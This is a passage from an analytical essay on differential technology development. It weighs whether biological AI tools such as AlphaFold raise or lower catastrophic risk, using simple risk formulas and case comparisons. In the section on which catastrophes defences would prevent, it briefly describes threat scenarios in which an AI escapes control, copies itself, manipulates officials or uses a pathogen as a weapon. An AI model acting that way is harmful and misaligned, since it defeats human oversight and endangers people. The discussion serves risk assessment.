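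Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers a stronger claim, that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. The forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes his argument that even if this is true, steering research isn't futile, because a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of vaccines. Nothing obvious prevented people from inventing them before they began long sea voyages, and if they had, the Americas might have escaped their worst epidemics.

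Sandberg also reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when one authority could decide. Protein models meet none of these conditions. AlphaFold 2's training needed the equivalent of about eight modern AI chips, and millions of researchers use its predictions. By these criteria, speeding up defences is more practical than stopping the models. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

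*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as code locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology without changing it. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The table gives examples of these classes in biology, mostly from Sandberg, and in AI.

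| Class | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Increases risk | Experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily | General agents that are more capable but no easier to control |
| Safety | Deliberate weak points in the pathogens that scientists modify | Training methods that keep a system's aims in line with people's |
| Defence | Vaccines against a whole family of viruses | Software repairs that keep AI attackers out |
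| Substitute | Animal vaccines that do the job of self-spreading ones without spreading | Tool AI in place of a general agent |

### Where protein structure prediction fits

AlphaFold does not fit any of these classes well. It does not make language models safer, and it can substitute for general AI only in predicting the structures of biological molecules. It is closest to a defensive technology, but a predicted structure offers protection only once someone uses it to develop a vaccine, drug or test, and the same structure might help someone design a harmful protein.

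Sandberg thinks differential development works best when a technology acts directly on the problem, and is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. Structure prediction is narrow compared with a chatbot, but it has many uses within biology, so it is much harder to classify as protective than a vaccine against a known virus.

Bostrom's original paper has a category that suits AlphaFold better. He called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless countries that one considers responsible make them first. He added that they can still help against natural hazards. A simple model shows how much defensive benefit a tool needs before it counts as protective:

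expected harm = number of attacks × average harm from each attack.

If a tool makes attacks more frequent by a fraction a, and the defences it supports reduce the harm from each by a fraction d, expected harm changes by a factor of (1 + a) × (1 − d). The two effects cancel when

d = a / (1 + a).

If a tool led to 10 per cent more attacks, defences would have to reduce the harm from each by about 9 per cent to keep total harm the same. AlphaFold probably increases the number of attacks very little, because nobody has documented an attack that used such a tool and laboratory work remains the main obstacle. So even a small improvement in defence would make it protective on balance. A design tool that let experts make deadlier pathogens would increase both the number of attacks and the harm from each, so it would need to help defenders much more.

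### When one technology brings another

Work on a safe technology can also bring a dangerous one closer. Bostrom's main example in *Superintelligence* is whole brain emulation, scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. An emulation might keep human values such as compassion, which could make it safer than an AI that programmers build from nothing. But the research would also teach scientists how brains produce intelligence, and they could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either emulation or AI built from nothing, because it would be hard to understand and might have no human values. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes emulation and neuromorphic AI as coupled technologies.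 *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation, predicts that work on emulation would be applied to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts this as a general rule but recommends looking at particular tools. Both technologies need neuroscience and powerful computers, but emulation also needs extremely detailed data from inside living brains, which Eth thinks only nanoscale probes can provide. Better probes would therefore help emulation more.

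Suppose neuromorphic AI is 18 years away and brain emulation is 20. If research brings both forward by five years, neuromorphic AI still arrives first, in 13 years, and emulation follows in 15. If research instead brings emulation forward by five years and neuromorphic AI by only one, emulation arrives first, in 15 years, and neuromorphic AI follows in 17.

Structure prediction is much more closely linked to protein design than to general AI, so its effect on design matters more for judging AlphaFold's protective value. Eth's advice to look at particular tools applies here too, because some protein tools favour defenders much more than others do. For example, software that recognises dangerous sequences in DNA orders is of little use to anyone who doesn't sell DNA.

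### The protective argument

The claim that a biological AI tool lowers general AI risk by strengthening defences has four premises:

1. The tool speeds up vaccines, treatments, diagnostics or the detection of dangerous material.
2. The resulting defences are in use before the threat arrives.
3. They reduce the harm from catastrophes that general AI makes more likely.
4. Attackers gain less from the tool than defenders do.

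There is good evidence that protein tools can speed up some protective work. Researchers at Oxford had struggled for years to get a clear structure of a protein that the malaria parasite needs to spread through mosquitoes. Combining their measurements with an AlphaFold prediction allowed them to publish a structure in 2022 that shows where antibodies attach, which helps in designing a vaccine.

In January 2025 a team led by David Baker reported that it had used AI to design proteins that block toxins from cobras and related snakes, and AlphaFold 2 to check the designs. Among mice given a lethal dose of toxin and treated with the proteins, between 80 and 100 per cent survived, depending on the toxin and the treatment. Nobody had yet tested the proteins in people, but the experiment shows that AI can design a working antidote from knowledge of its target.

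SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine made using protein design, has already reached patients. Scientists at the University of Washington designed its protein particle, which assembles itself and displays 60 copies of part of the virus's spike. South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, after a trial with about 4,000 adults in which it produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies as AstraZeneca's vaccine. The designers relied on older software based largely on physics, so the vaccine is stronger evidence for the value of protein design in general than for the value of AI.

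SKYCovione also shows why timing matters. It arrived 18 months after the first COVID-19 vaccines, when most South Koreans had already received other vaccines, and its maker soon stopped production because few people wanted it.

Better design could not have saved much time with the first vaccines either. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled their vaccine's sequence two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days, and testing and manufacture took nearly all the rest. The researchers could work so quickly because years of laboratory studies on related coronaviruses had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. For a virus that nobody had studied, a structure predictor might replace some of that work. It would save the most time if scientists used it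 before an outbreak.

### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening helps prevent attacks. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and investigate any close match. Sandberg considers better screening a good target for differential development because this comparison is too easy to evade.

AI protein design made this weakness more serious because it can suggest proteins that have unfamiliar sequences but might still work like a known toxin. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a test of four screening programs. Working only on computers, the team used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and predicted the variants' structures to judge which would probably still function. Some of the programs missed many of the variants. The team shared its findings with the developers before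 publication, and several updated their software. On average, the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

In this case structure prediction directly helped defenders, who made the repair before anyone is known to have exploited the gap. But the repair mostly restored protection that AI design tools had weakened, so the case is stronger evidence that defenders can keep up than that biological AI has put them ahead. Screening protects people only if DNA suppliers use it.

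### Which catastrophes the defences would prevent

Vaccines, treatments and screening protect mainly against pandemics. They would help if somebody used general-purpose AI to engineer a pathogen, but their benefit against natural outbreaks does not reduce the risk from general AI. They would not stop an AI system from copying itself to other computers, manipulating officials or taking over factories, nor would they stop a society from gradually handing its important decisions to machines.

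The categories overlap somewhat, because an AI that had escaped control might use a pathogen as a weapon. Biological defences would then block that plan, but the benefit would depend on whether the AI had another. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, with two percentage points from engineered pandemics that people cause with its help, six from loss of control and two from disruption of society. Suppose also that scenarios in which a pathogen is the AI's main weapon account for one of the six points.

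Defences that stopped half of all engineered pandemics would cut the risk from misuse by one percentage point. They would also block half of the loss-of-control cases that depend on a pathogen, but if the AI found another method in half of those blocked cases, the risk would fall by only another quarter of a point. The total risk would fall from 10 per cent to 8.75 per cent. If AlphaFold accounted for one fiftieth of the improvement in defences, its share of the reduction would be 0.025 percentage points. The true numbers could be very different, but most of the risk in this example comes from causes that vaccines cannot prevent.

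### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a political programme around a similar idea, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He argues that over the past century, better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy by far more than even the world wars lowered it, so he thinks delaying technology does great harm.

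Buterin does not think market forces alone will select the safest inventions. The ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because concern about the climate brought engineers and money into the field. He therefore wants deliberate support for technologies that make defence easier than attack. The interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) covers four categories of defence: biological defence, physical protection, computer security and protection against false information.

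Buterin argues that free societies do best when people can easily protect themselves. When attack is easier than defence, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a powerful protector who may never give up control. He therefore wants defences that work without a central authority. He thinks such authorities can create danger themselves, and his examples from the pandemic include the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

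To show what such defences could do, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers recognise the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and open instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Air filters have already cut transmission heavily. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. Some rough numbers show what the filters would have to achieve. If these precautions prevent 80 per cent of the infections that those people would otherwise pass on, transmission falls to

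1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52

of its previous level. Each patient must infect fewer than one other person for the outbreak to shrink, so the filters must already have brought the number below 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. For a virus that would otherwise spread to six people from each patient, they would have to block more than two thirds of transmission. In this imagined success, filters, testers and masks do most of the work, and a protein model would contribute mainly to the vaccine.

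AlphaFold's free database fits Buterin's wish to spread power widely. For riskier tools, however, spreading power can conflict with favouring defensive technology, because nobody can screen how people use a downloaded model.

Buterin found one objection especially compelling, which is that there won't be time to build all these defences if general AI matches people in about three years and far surpasses them three years later. On this view, governments must also slow the dangerous technology. Buterin opposed slowing or pausing AI in the 2024 interview, but in *d/acc* he accepts that stronger measures might be necessary and starts with legal liability for harm. Liability could fall on AI's users, suppliers and developers, and also on the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give owners a reason to secure their equipment.

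If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. So even a leading advocate of defensive technology thinks it might have to be combined with a way to slow general AI.

### The same knowledge can serve both sides

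Bostrom warned in 2002 that better medicine might not keep pace with better biological weapons. He cited Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile with a modified mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed all of the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

Attackers also have the advantage of choosing one pathogen and one moment, while defenders have to prepare for many. But defenders have far more people and money, and they can share results openly and test them in proper laboratories. A structure predictor is more useful to people who can run thousands of follow-up experiments, which favours pharmaceutical companies over small groups working in secret. A hostile state could also run those experiments, so defenders have less of an advantage against governments.

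An attacker can use a vaccine to protect one population while leaving another exposed. Nielsen raises this possibility but still judges vaccines to be clearly defensive overall. Access therefore matters when assessing a vaccine's risk, because a vaccine that reaches every country is much harder to use this way.

### Effects are hard to foresee

Inventors and officials have often misjudged how a technology would change warfare. Sandberg recalls Hiram Maxim's claim that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to build a stealth bomber.

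A technology intended for defense is not always protective. Nielsen points out that a missile shield could protect a country from attack, or make it more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help people defend themselves against tiny self-replicating machines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call such work protective, because public fears have shifted from those machines to AI.

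Sandberg replies that some effects are easier to predict. An experiment meant to make a pathogen spread more easily is dangerous because of its purpose. Effects are also easier to foresee when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can learn from earlier versions. AlphaFold meets these conditions only partly. Its accuracy jumped in 2020 and researchers everywhere soon had access, but later protein models have developed over several years.

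Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds. But as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, people understand a technology best after it has spread, when they have the least control over it. A company can withdraw an online service after an unfavorable assessment, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the assessment before release matters most for open models.

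Sandberg also argues that disagreement helps defensive projects, because one willing funder is enough. If ten funders judge a good project independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one supports it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a harmful project is more likely to be funded when there are many independent funders. If each of ten has a 5 per cent chance of backing it by mistake, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Having many independent funders therefore makes the most sense for research that could do little damage even if funding it was a mistake.

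### Defences have to reach people

A defensive technology protects people only if it is used. For example, according to Sandberg's history of nuclear code locks, the US government ordered the locks in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, adopted them slowly, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

Some of the most promising biological defences need little new science. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for countering catastrophic pandemics, estimates that 40 million high-quality respirators would cost $50 each. The total is $2 billion, about as much as Isomorphic Labs raised in 2026. If a respirator lets through only one hundredth of the particles in both directions, and both people in a room wear one, the dose passing between them falls to

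1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of what it would have been. This works against an unknown pathogen, with no need to predict its proteins.

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* similarly favours protection that runs all the time, such as far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air and could end an outbreak before anyone noticed it. It also acknowledges arguments for vaccines and drugs, including that no law of physics prevents people from developing and distributing a vaccine within a day, and that several imperfect layers of defence can together stop what any single layer would miss.

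Protein models could contribute most to vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Governments could test and stockpile these before an attack, without knowing which virus in the family an attacker would use. Somebody would still have to pay for the trials and factories years before there was a disease to treat.

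## A procedure for judging a new advance

A single advance can bring general AI closer, help people do harm and strengthen society's defences at the same time. An assessor has to consider each effect separately, then express them all as changes in the chance of catastrophe. Six questions cover the main ways an advance can change that chance.

### The six questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What it affects |
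|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the advance contain a method that works elsewhere? | Tests of the method in general models, and later papers that reuse it | When general AI arrives |
| 2. Is its output an input to AI development? | Measured savings in training time, chips or electricity | When general AI arrives |
| 3. Does it move money or people towards general AI, or away from it? | Investment records, and where staff came from and went | When general AI arrives |
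| 4. What harm can people do with it, alone or with a general model? | Trials with experts, novices and AI agents, and the terms of access | Misuse |
| 5. What defences does it make possible, and will people deploy them in time? | Vaccines in trials, stockpiles, screening software in use | Protection |
| 6. What would have happened without it? | Rival projects and how far behind they were | Every other answer |

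The first questions rely on evidence that is easier to gather. Anyone can search for papers that reuse a method, and developers often publish how much computing a new technique saves. Evidence about misuse may require a laboratory trial, and it can take years to show that a defence works. If the first three answers are all no, the assessor can ignore general AI's arrival date and concentrate on misuse and defence. A yes means little without an estimate of the effect's size. For example, researchers have reused AlphaFold 2's triangle updates for clustering problems without bringing general AI any closer.

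The sixth question applies to an advance's benefits as well as its harms. People often excuse the harms because somebody else would soon have made the advance, but still give it full credit for the benefits. A critic objected to this in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano's defence of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If other people would have developed the technique anyway, the critic argued, then the work did no good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, so we have to estimate the size of both the good and bad effects. For example, if a rival would have matched it three years later, AlphaFold 2 deserves credit only for what vaccine research gained from having it three years sooner.

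### A model for small changes

For an advance with small effects, the answers combine into one sum:

change in risk = r × t + m − d.

Here t is the number of months by which general AI comes sooner, and is negative if it comes later. r is the risk added by each month of lost preparation, m is the added risk from misuse, and d is the risk that new defences remove. The result is in percentage points. For general AI risk, m and d should exclude harm that involves no general-purpose AI, which counts only towards the total risk of catastrophe.

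Take r = 0.05, t = 0.1, m = 0.01 and d = 0.02. These numbers are illustrative. They give

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.005,

so the advance lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. The effects cancel when

t = (d − m) / r = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 months,

which is about six days. If the advance brought general AI forward by nine days (t = 0.3), it would raise the risk by 0.005 points instead. When m is larger than d, the break-even point is negative, and the advance lowers the risk only if it delays general AI.

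The sum works only for small changes. A month of preparation may be worth more at one time than at another, so r does not stay constant if t is large. The terms also affect one another, since a protein design tool becomes more dangerous as general agents get better at operating it.

### Which of these numbers anyone has estimated

Christiano has tried to estimate t for RLHF. A footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives a "wild" guess that Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That is probably below the six-day break-even point in the example. But the critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted that this might be 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and thought an increase of that size could bring general AI forward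 by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. The verdict on RLHF therefore depends on how much of ChatGPT's success it caused, which Christiano and the critic never settled.

Nobody has measured r, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, provides a way to think about it. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Suppose general AI would carry a 10 per cent risk if it arrived now, and safety work removes 6 per cent of that risk each year. Losing a month of the work then adds

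10 × (1 − 0.94^(1/12)) ≈ 0.05 percentage points.

If safety work removed 30 per cent a year, r would be about 0.3, and the break-even point in the example would fall from six days to one.

Bostrom also expects the pace of safety work to change. He assumes it is moderate while researchers can study only weaker systems, very fast in the first weeks or months after they have the full system, and slower after that. Losing a month from a pause just before deployment would therefore set safety work back much more than losing a month today. Scientific advances mostly shorten the earlier period, which points to a lower r, unless they also intensify competition so much that nobody pauses before deployment.

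Even the sign of r is in dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technology equally can make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. The world spends less time at each dangerous stage, and it becomes rich sooner, which makes people willing to give up more for safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) finds that delaying advanced AI lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with the other threats to humanity. By contrast, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives reasons to think that AI would go better if it arrived later. One is that AI would probably improve more gradually, giving institutions time to respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result gives little support to an advance that speeds up AI alone, because the rest of society does not speed up with it. For such advances,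 r is probably positive.

The best estimates of m and d concern language models, not biological tools. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives estimates from 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters of the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a flu virus, the median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

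These figures need scaling down before they go into the sum, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far more likely than a global catastrophe. If one such epidemic in a hundred became a catastrophe, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent would add 0.012 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year. If only one in a thousand did, it would add 0.0012 points. A single biological tool would presumably add less, since the forecast covers language models in general.

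Small changes in the assumptions also change the results substantially. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* turns test results into risk estimates. In GovAI's summary of the report, more capable AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. In the full report, a slightly different scenario raises it from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent.

New evidence can narrow the range of forecasts, however. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of the trial in which language models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak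 would be about twice as high.

The index produced by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the nearest thing to a published procedure for judging biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how assessors sorted 1,131 tools into eight categories and chose 57 of the most advanced. They scored each one on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability, then combined the scores. RAND also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its features and the developer's release plans, and suggest safeguards. It will not certify that a model is safe. The index and the calculator help to answer the fourth question. Neither estimates how much a tool strengthens defences or brings general AI forward, so a Red rating does not mean that a tool raises the total risk.

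### Five advances compared

The table lists a verdict for each of five advances. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely that verdict is to be right, and "no real change" means an effect smaller than 0.001 percentage points.

| Advance | Effect on the risk | Confidence | Answer that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Very slightly lower | 60 per cent | Defences outweigh the money it attracted |
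| Evo 2, a genome model | Slightly higher | 65 per cent | Possible harm, with open access |
| AlphaEvolve | Higher | 80 per cent | Its output makes AI cheaper to develop |
| GraphCast, a weather model | No real change | 95 per cent | No route of any size |
| A proof found by a general model | No real change from the proof itself | 85 per cent | The model would have existed without it |

AlphaFold 2 is the closest call. Its methods have done little for general AI and its predictions are not an input to AI development, so t depends mainly on money and people. Suppose its prestige raised investment in AI by 1 per cent. At the rate Christiano used for ChatGPT, that is worth about three days, or t = 0.1. Let m be 0.001, since AlphaFold doesn't design anything, and d be 0.01, since it speeds up only part of vaccine research and rivals would soon have caught up. With r at 0.05, the change is

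0.05 × 0.1 + 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.004.

If AlphaFold raised investment by 2 per cent instead, the result would be +0.001. The available evidence cannot distinguish between 1 and 2 per cent, so confidence in the direction of the effect is low. Confidence that the effect is small can be much higher, because none of the six answers suggests a large one.

Evo 2 has more potential for harm. In 2025 researchers used genome models from the Evo family to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot, but the experiment also shows that a model can help design something that reproduces. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, which lowers m, but they released the model openly, which raises it. Much of the added danger would come from experts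 who don't need general AI, so the effect on general AI risk is smaller than the effect on total risk. This verdict could easily be wrong, because Peppin and colleagues found the research on such tools immature and often speculative.

For AlphaEvolve, the answer to the second question determines whether it raises or lowers risk. Its faster matrix calculation and better scheduling together moved Google's progress forward by nearly six days, or about 0.19 months, if all the recovered computing went to AI. At r = 0.05, that adds 0.009 percentage points of risk. This estimate is probably too high, since Google's engineers might have found similar savings within months and other companies did not benefit from these. But AlphaEvolve has no known defensive use large enough to offset even a small speed-up, and it keeps finding new savings. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether r is positive.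 Because AlphaEvolve runs on a general-purpose model, this result is weak evidence about domain-specific AI.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, forecasts the world's weather ten days ahead in under a minute on a single chip. It was trained on decades of weather records, using a type of neural network that researchers had already used to simulate physical systems. Better forecasts help electricity companies plan for wind and sunshine, which benefits all their customers, including data centres. Earlier storm warnings save lives, but they would not stop an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped control. Armies also use forecasts, but they already had good ones. Since each of these effects on the risk from general AI is close to zero, we can judge whether GraphCast was worth building by its benefits.

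When an AI system proves a theorem, an assessor should judge the proof separately from the system that found it. Suppose a general-purpose model proves a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model would reason just as well without the proof, so the proof changes the risk only through its effect on people. It may attract investors or persuade governments to prepare sooner. The training that made the proof possible, however, is progress in general AI and very likely raises the risk. The assessor should also read the theorem to see how it could be used. A proof that yields a much faster way to multiply matrices would make AI cheaper to train, and one that breaks a widely used encryption method would help attackers.

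### When the sign itself is uncertain

Critics can fairly say that a sum of four guesses doesn't show whether an advance is good or bad. The table below keeps m and d from the first example and varies r and t widely. Each cell is the change in risk, in percentage points.

| | t = 0.02 months | t = 0.1 months | t = 0.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| r = 0.05 | −0.009 | −0.005 | +0.015 |
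| r = 0.25 | −0.005 | +0.015 | +0.115 |

Six of the nine combinations lower the risk. But if all nine are equally likely, the risk rises by about 0.011 points on average, because the change in the worst case is much larger than in the others. An advance that probably lowers the risk can therefore still raise it on average, and reporting only the likely direction leaves out the cases that matter most.

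Economists deal with this problem by running a model many times with different numbers. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses this method to estimate how much a society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. The average across runs is over 8 per cent of national income, but the best amount is zero in some runs, mainly those where the risk is low and prevention is ineffective. The method can support a decision without a confident forecast, but the result still depends on how likely the modeller thinks each set of numbers is.

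Anthony DiGiovanni rejects that step. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates an argument from a series of essays about unawareness, meaning that people cannot think of all the ways their actions might turn out. *Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact*, an earlier essay in the series, argues that unawareness leaves people unjustified in trusting their intuition that an action does more good than harm overall, or in dividing the future into broad scenarios and estimating an average value for each. According to the essay, the problem affects events as near as the rise of advanced AI. On this view, nobody has good grounds for giving the nine combinations equal weights, or any other exact weights, so the average means little.

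One reply in the discussion of *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* is that unknown effects tend to point the same way as known ones. If so, an analysis of the known effects would be right on average, though wrong in a large share of cases. This is hard to test because the unknown effects would first have to be discovered. The reply also helps least where the known effects nearly cancel, as they do for AlphaFold 2, because even a small unknown effect could reverse the verdict. GraphCast would matter to general AI risk only if it had a large unknown effect.

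People can often make a good decision without knowing whether an advance raises or lowers risk overall. The advance usually exists by the time anyone assesses it, so the choice is how to release it. Suppose open release of a model gives m = 0.010 and d = 0.020, while a service that screens its users gives m = 0.004 and d = 0.018. Compared with open release, screening removes 0.006 points of misuse and gives up 0.002 points of defence, so it lowers the risk by 0.004 points. If both kinds of release bring general AI forward equally, r and t drop out of the comparison. So do many of the model's unknown effects, because they would occur under either plan.

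Axios reports a similar proposal to give legitimate scientists the most access to the biological data that could do the most harm. Most drug companies already keep their tools and data private, so the proposal would mainly affect universities and research institutes that publish theirs.

Waiting can also be useful. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of the philosopher's work, suggests that people who cannot tell whether an action helps can save their resources until better evidence appears. A developer can similarly start with a screened service, since it can open the model later but cannot take back an open release. However, defenders also have to wait, which matters if the threat arrives first.

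Participants in a workshop for RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended if–then rules for cases where nobody can calculate the full risk. A developer might commit to restricting a protein design tool if a general agent could use it to pass a specified test. Such a rule needs a measurable warning sign but no estimate of r or t. It would work better for misuse than for the arrival of general AI, because no single test can measure how many days an advance has saved.

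### Many small advances

Judging advances one at a time can miss their combined effect. If 500 projects each raise the risk by 0.0009 points, each counts as "no real change" by the standard above, but together they add 0.45 points.

On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of better funding decisions making science progress 10 per cent faster. After ten years, science would be about a year ahead, and dangerous discoveries would come sooner along with useful ones. If AI alone got the same boost, t would be 12 months, and at r = 0.05 the added risk would be 0.6 percentage points. That is more than 100 times the effect in the first worked example, and r probably would not stay constant over so large a change.

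The remedy is to keep a running total for a whole field and record small results without rounding them. A funder should also estimate the effect of its whole programme, because projects can overlap or make one another more dangerous. For instance, ten protein models might each add little misuse risk but together allow an agent to complete a design that no single model could.

### Counting the benefits of science

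The sum measures risk and nothing else, so a positive result is not a reason by itself to stop an advance. An increase of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of human extinction costs, on average,

8 billion × 0.00005 = 400,000 lives

among people alive today. A treatment that saved 40,000 people a year would make up for that in ten years. Anyone who also counts future generations would want a much larger benefit, since extinction would prevent all of their lives.

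Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, makes this comparison for science as a whole, weighing gains in health and income against the danger of engineered pandemics. If he sets aside the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation, the returns to science are strongly positive. If he includes it, the answer depends on how much the long-run future matters and on whose forecasts he uses. Biosecurity experts and general forecasters disagree widely about how likely extinction is. Clancy's model doesn't cover general AI, but the same disagreement would affect the assessment of any advance whose estimated benefits exceed its estimated harms.

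A vaccine can appear on both sides of such a comparison. The lives it saves from ordinary disease count as a benefit of science, and its protection against an engineered pandemic counts toward d. Counting the same lives twice would make almost any medical tool look worthwhile.

The health benefits may also affect how long people are willing to wait for general AI. In Bostrom's model, delay is costly mainly because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose it became clear that medicine would cut the death rate by 90 per cent within five years, without general AI. A 50-year wait would then cost about as many deaths as

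5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years

of waiting at today's death rate, and safety researchers would have had half a century to work. Bostrom says specialised AI could in principle produce such a breakthrough, but thinks it more plausible if general AI is still decades away, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world.
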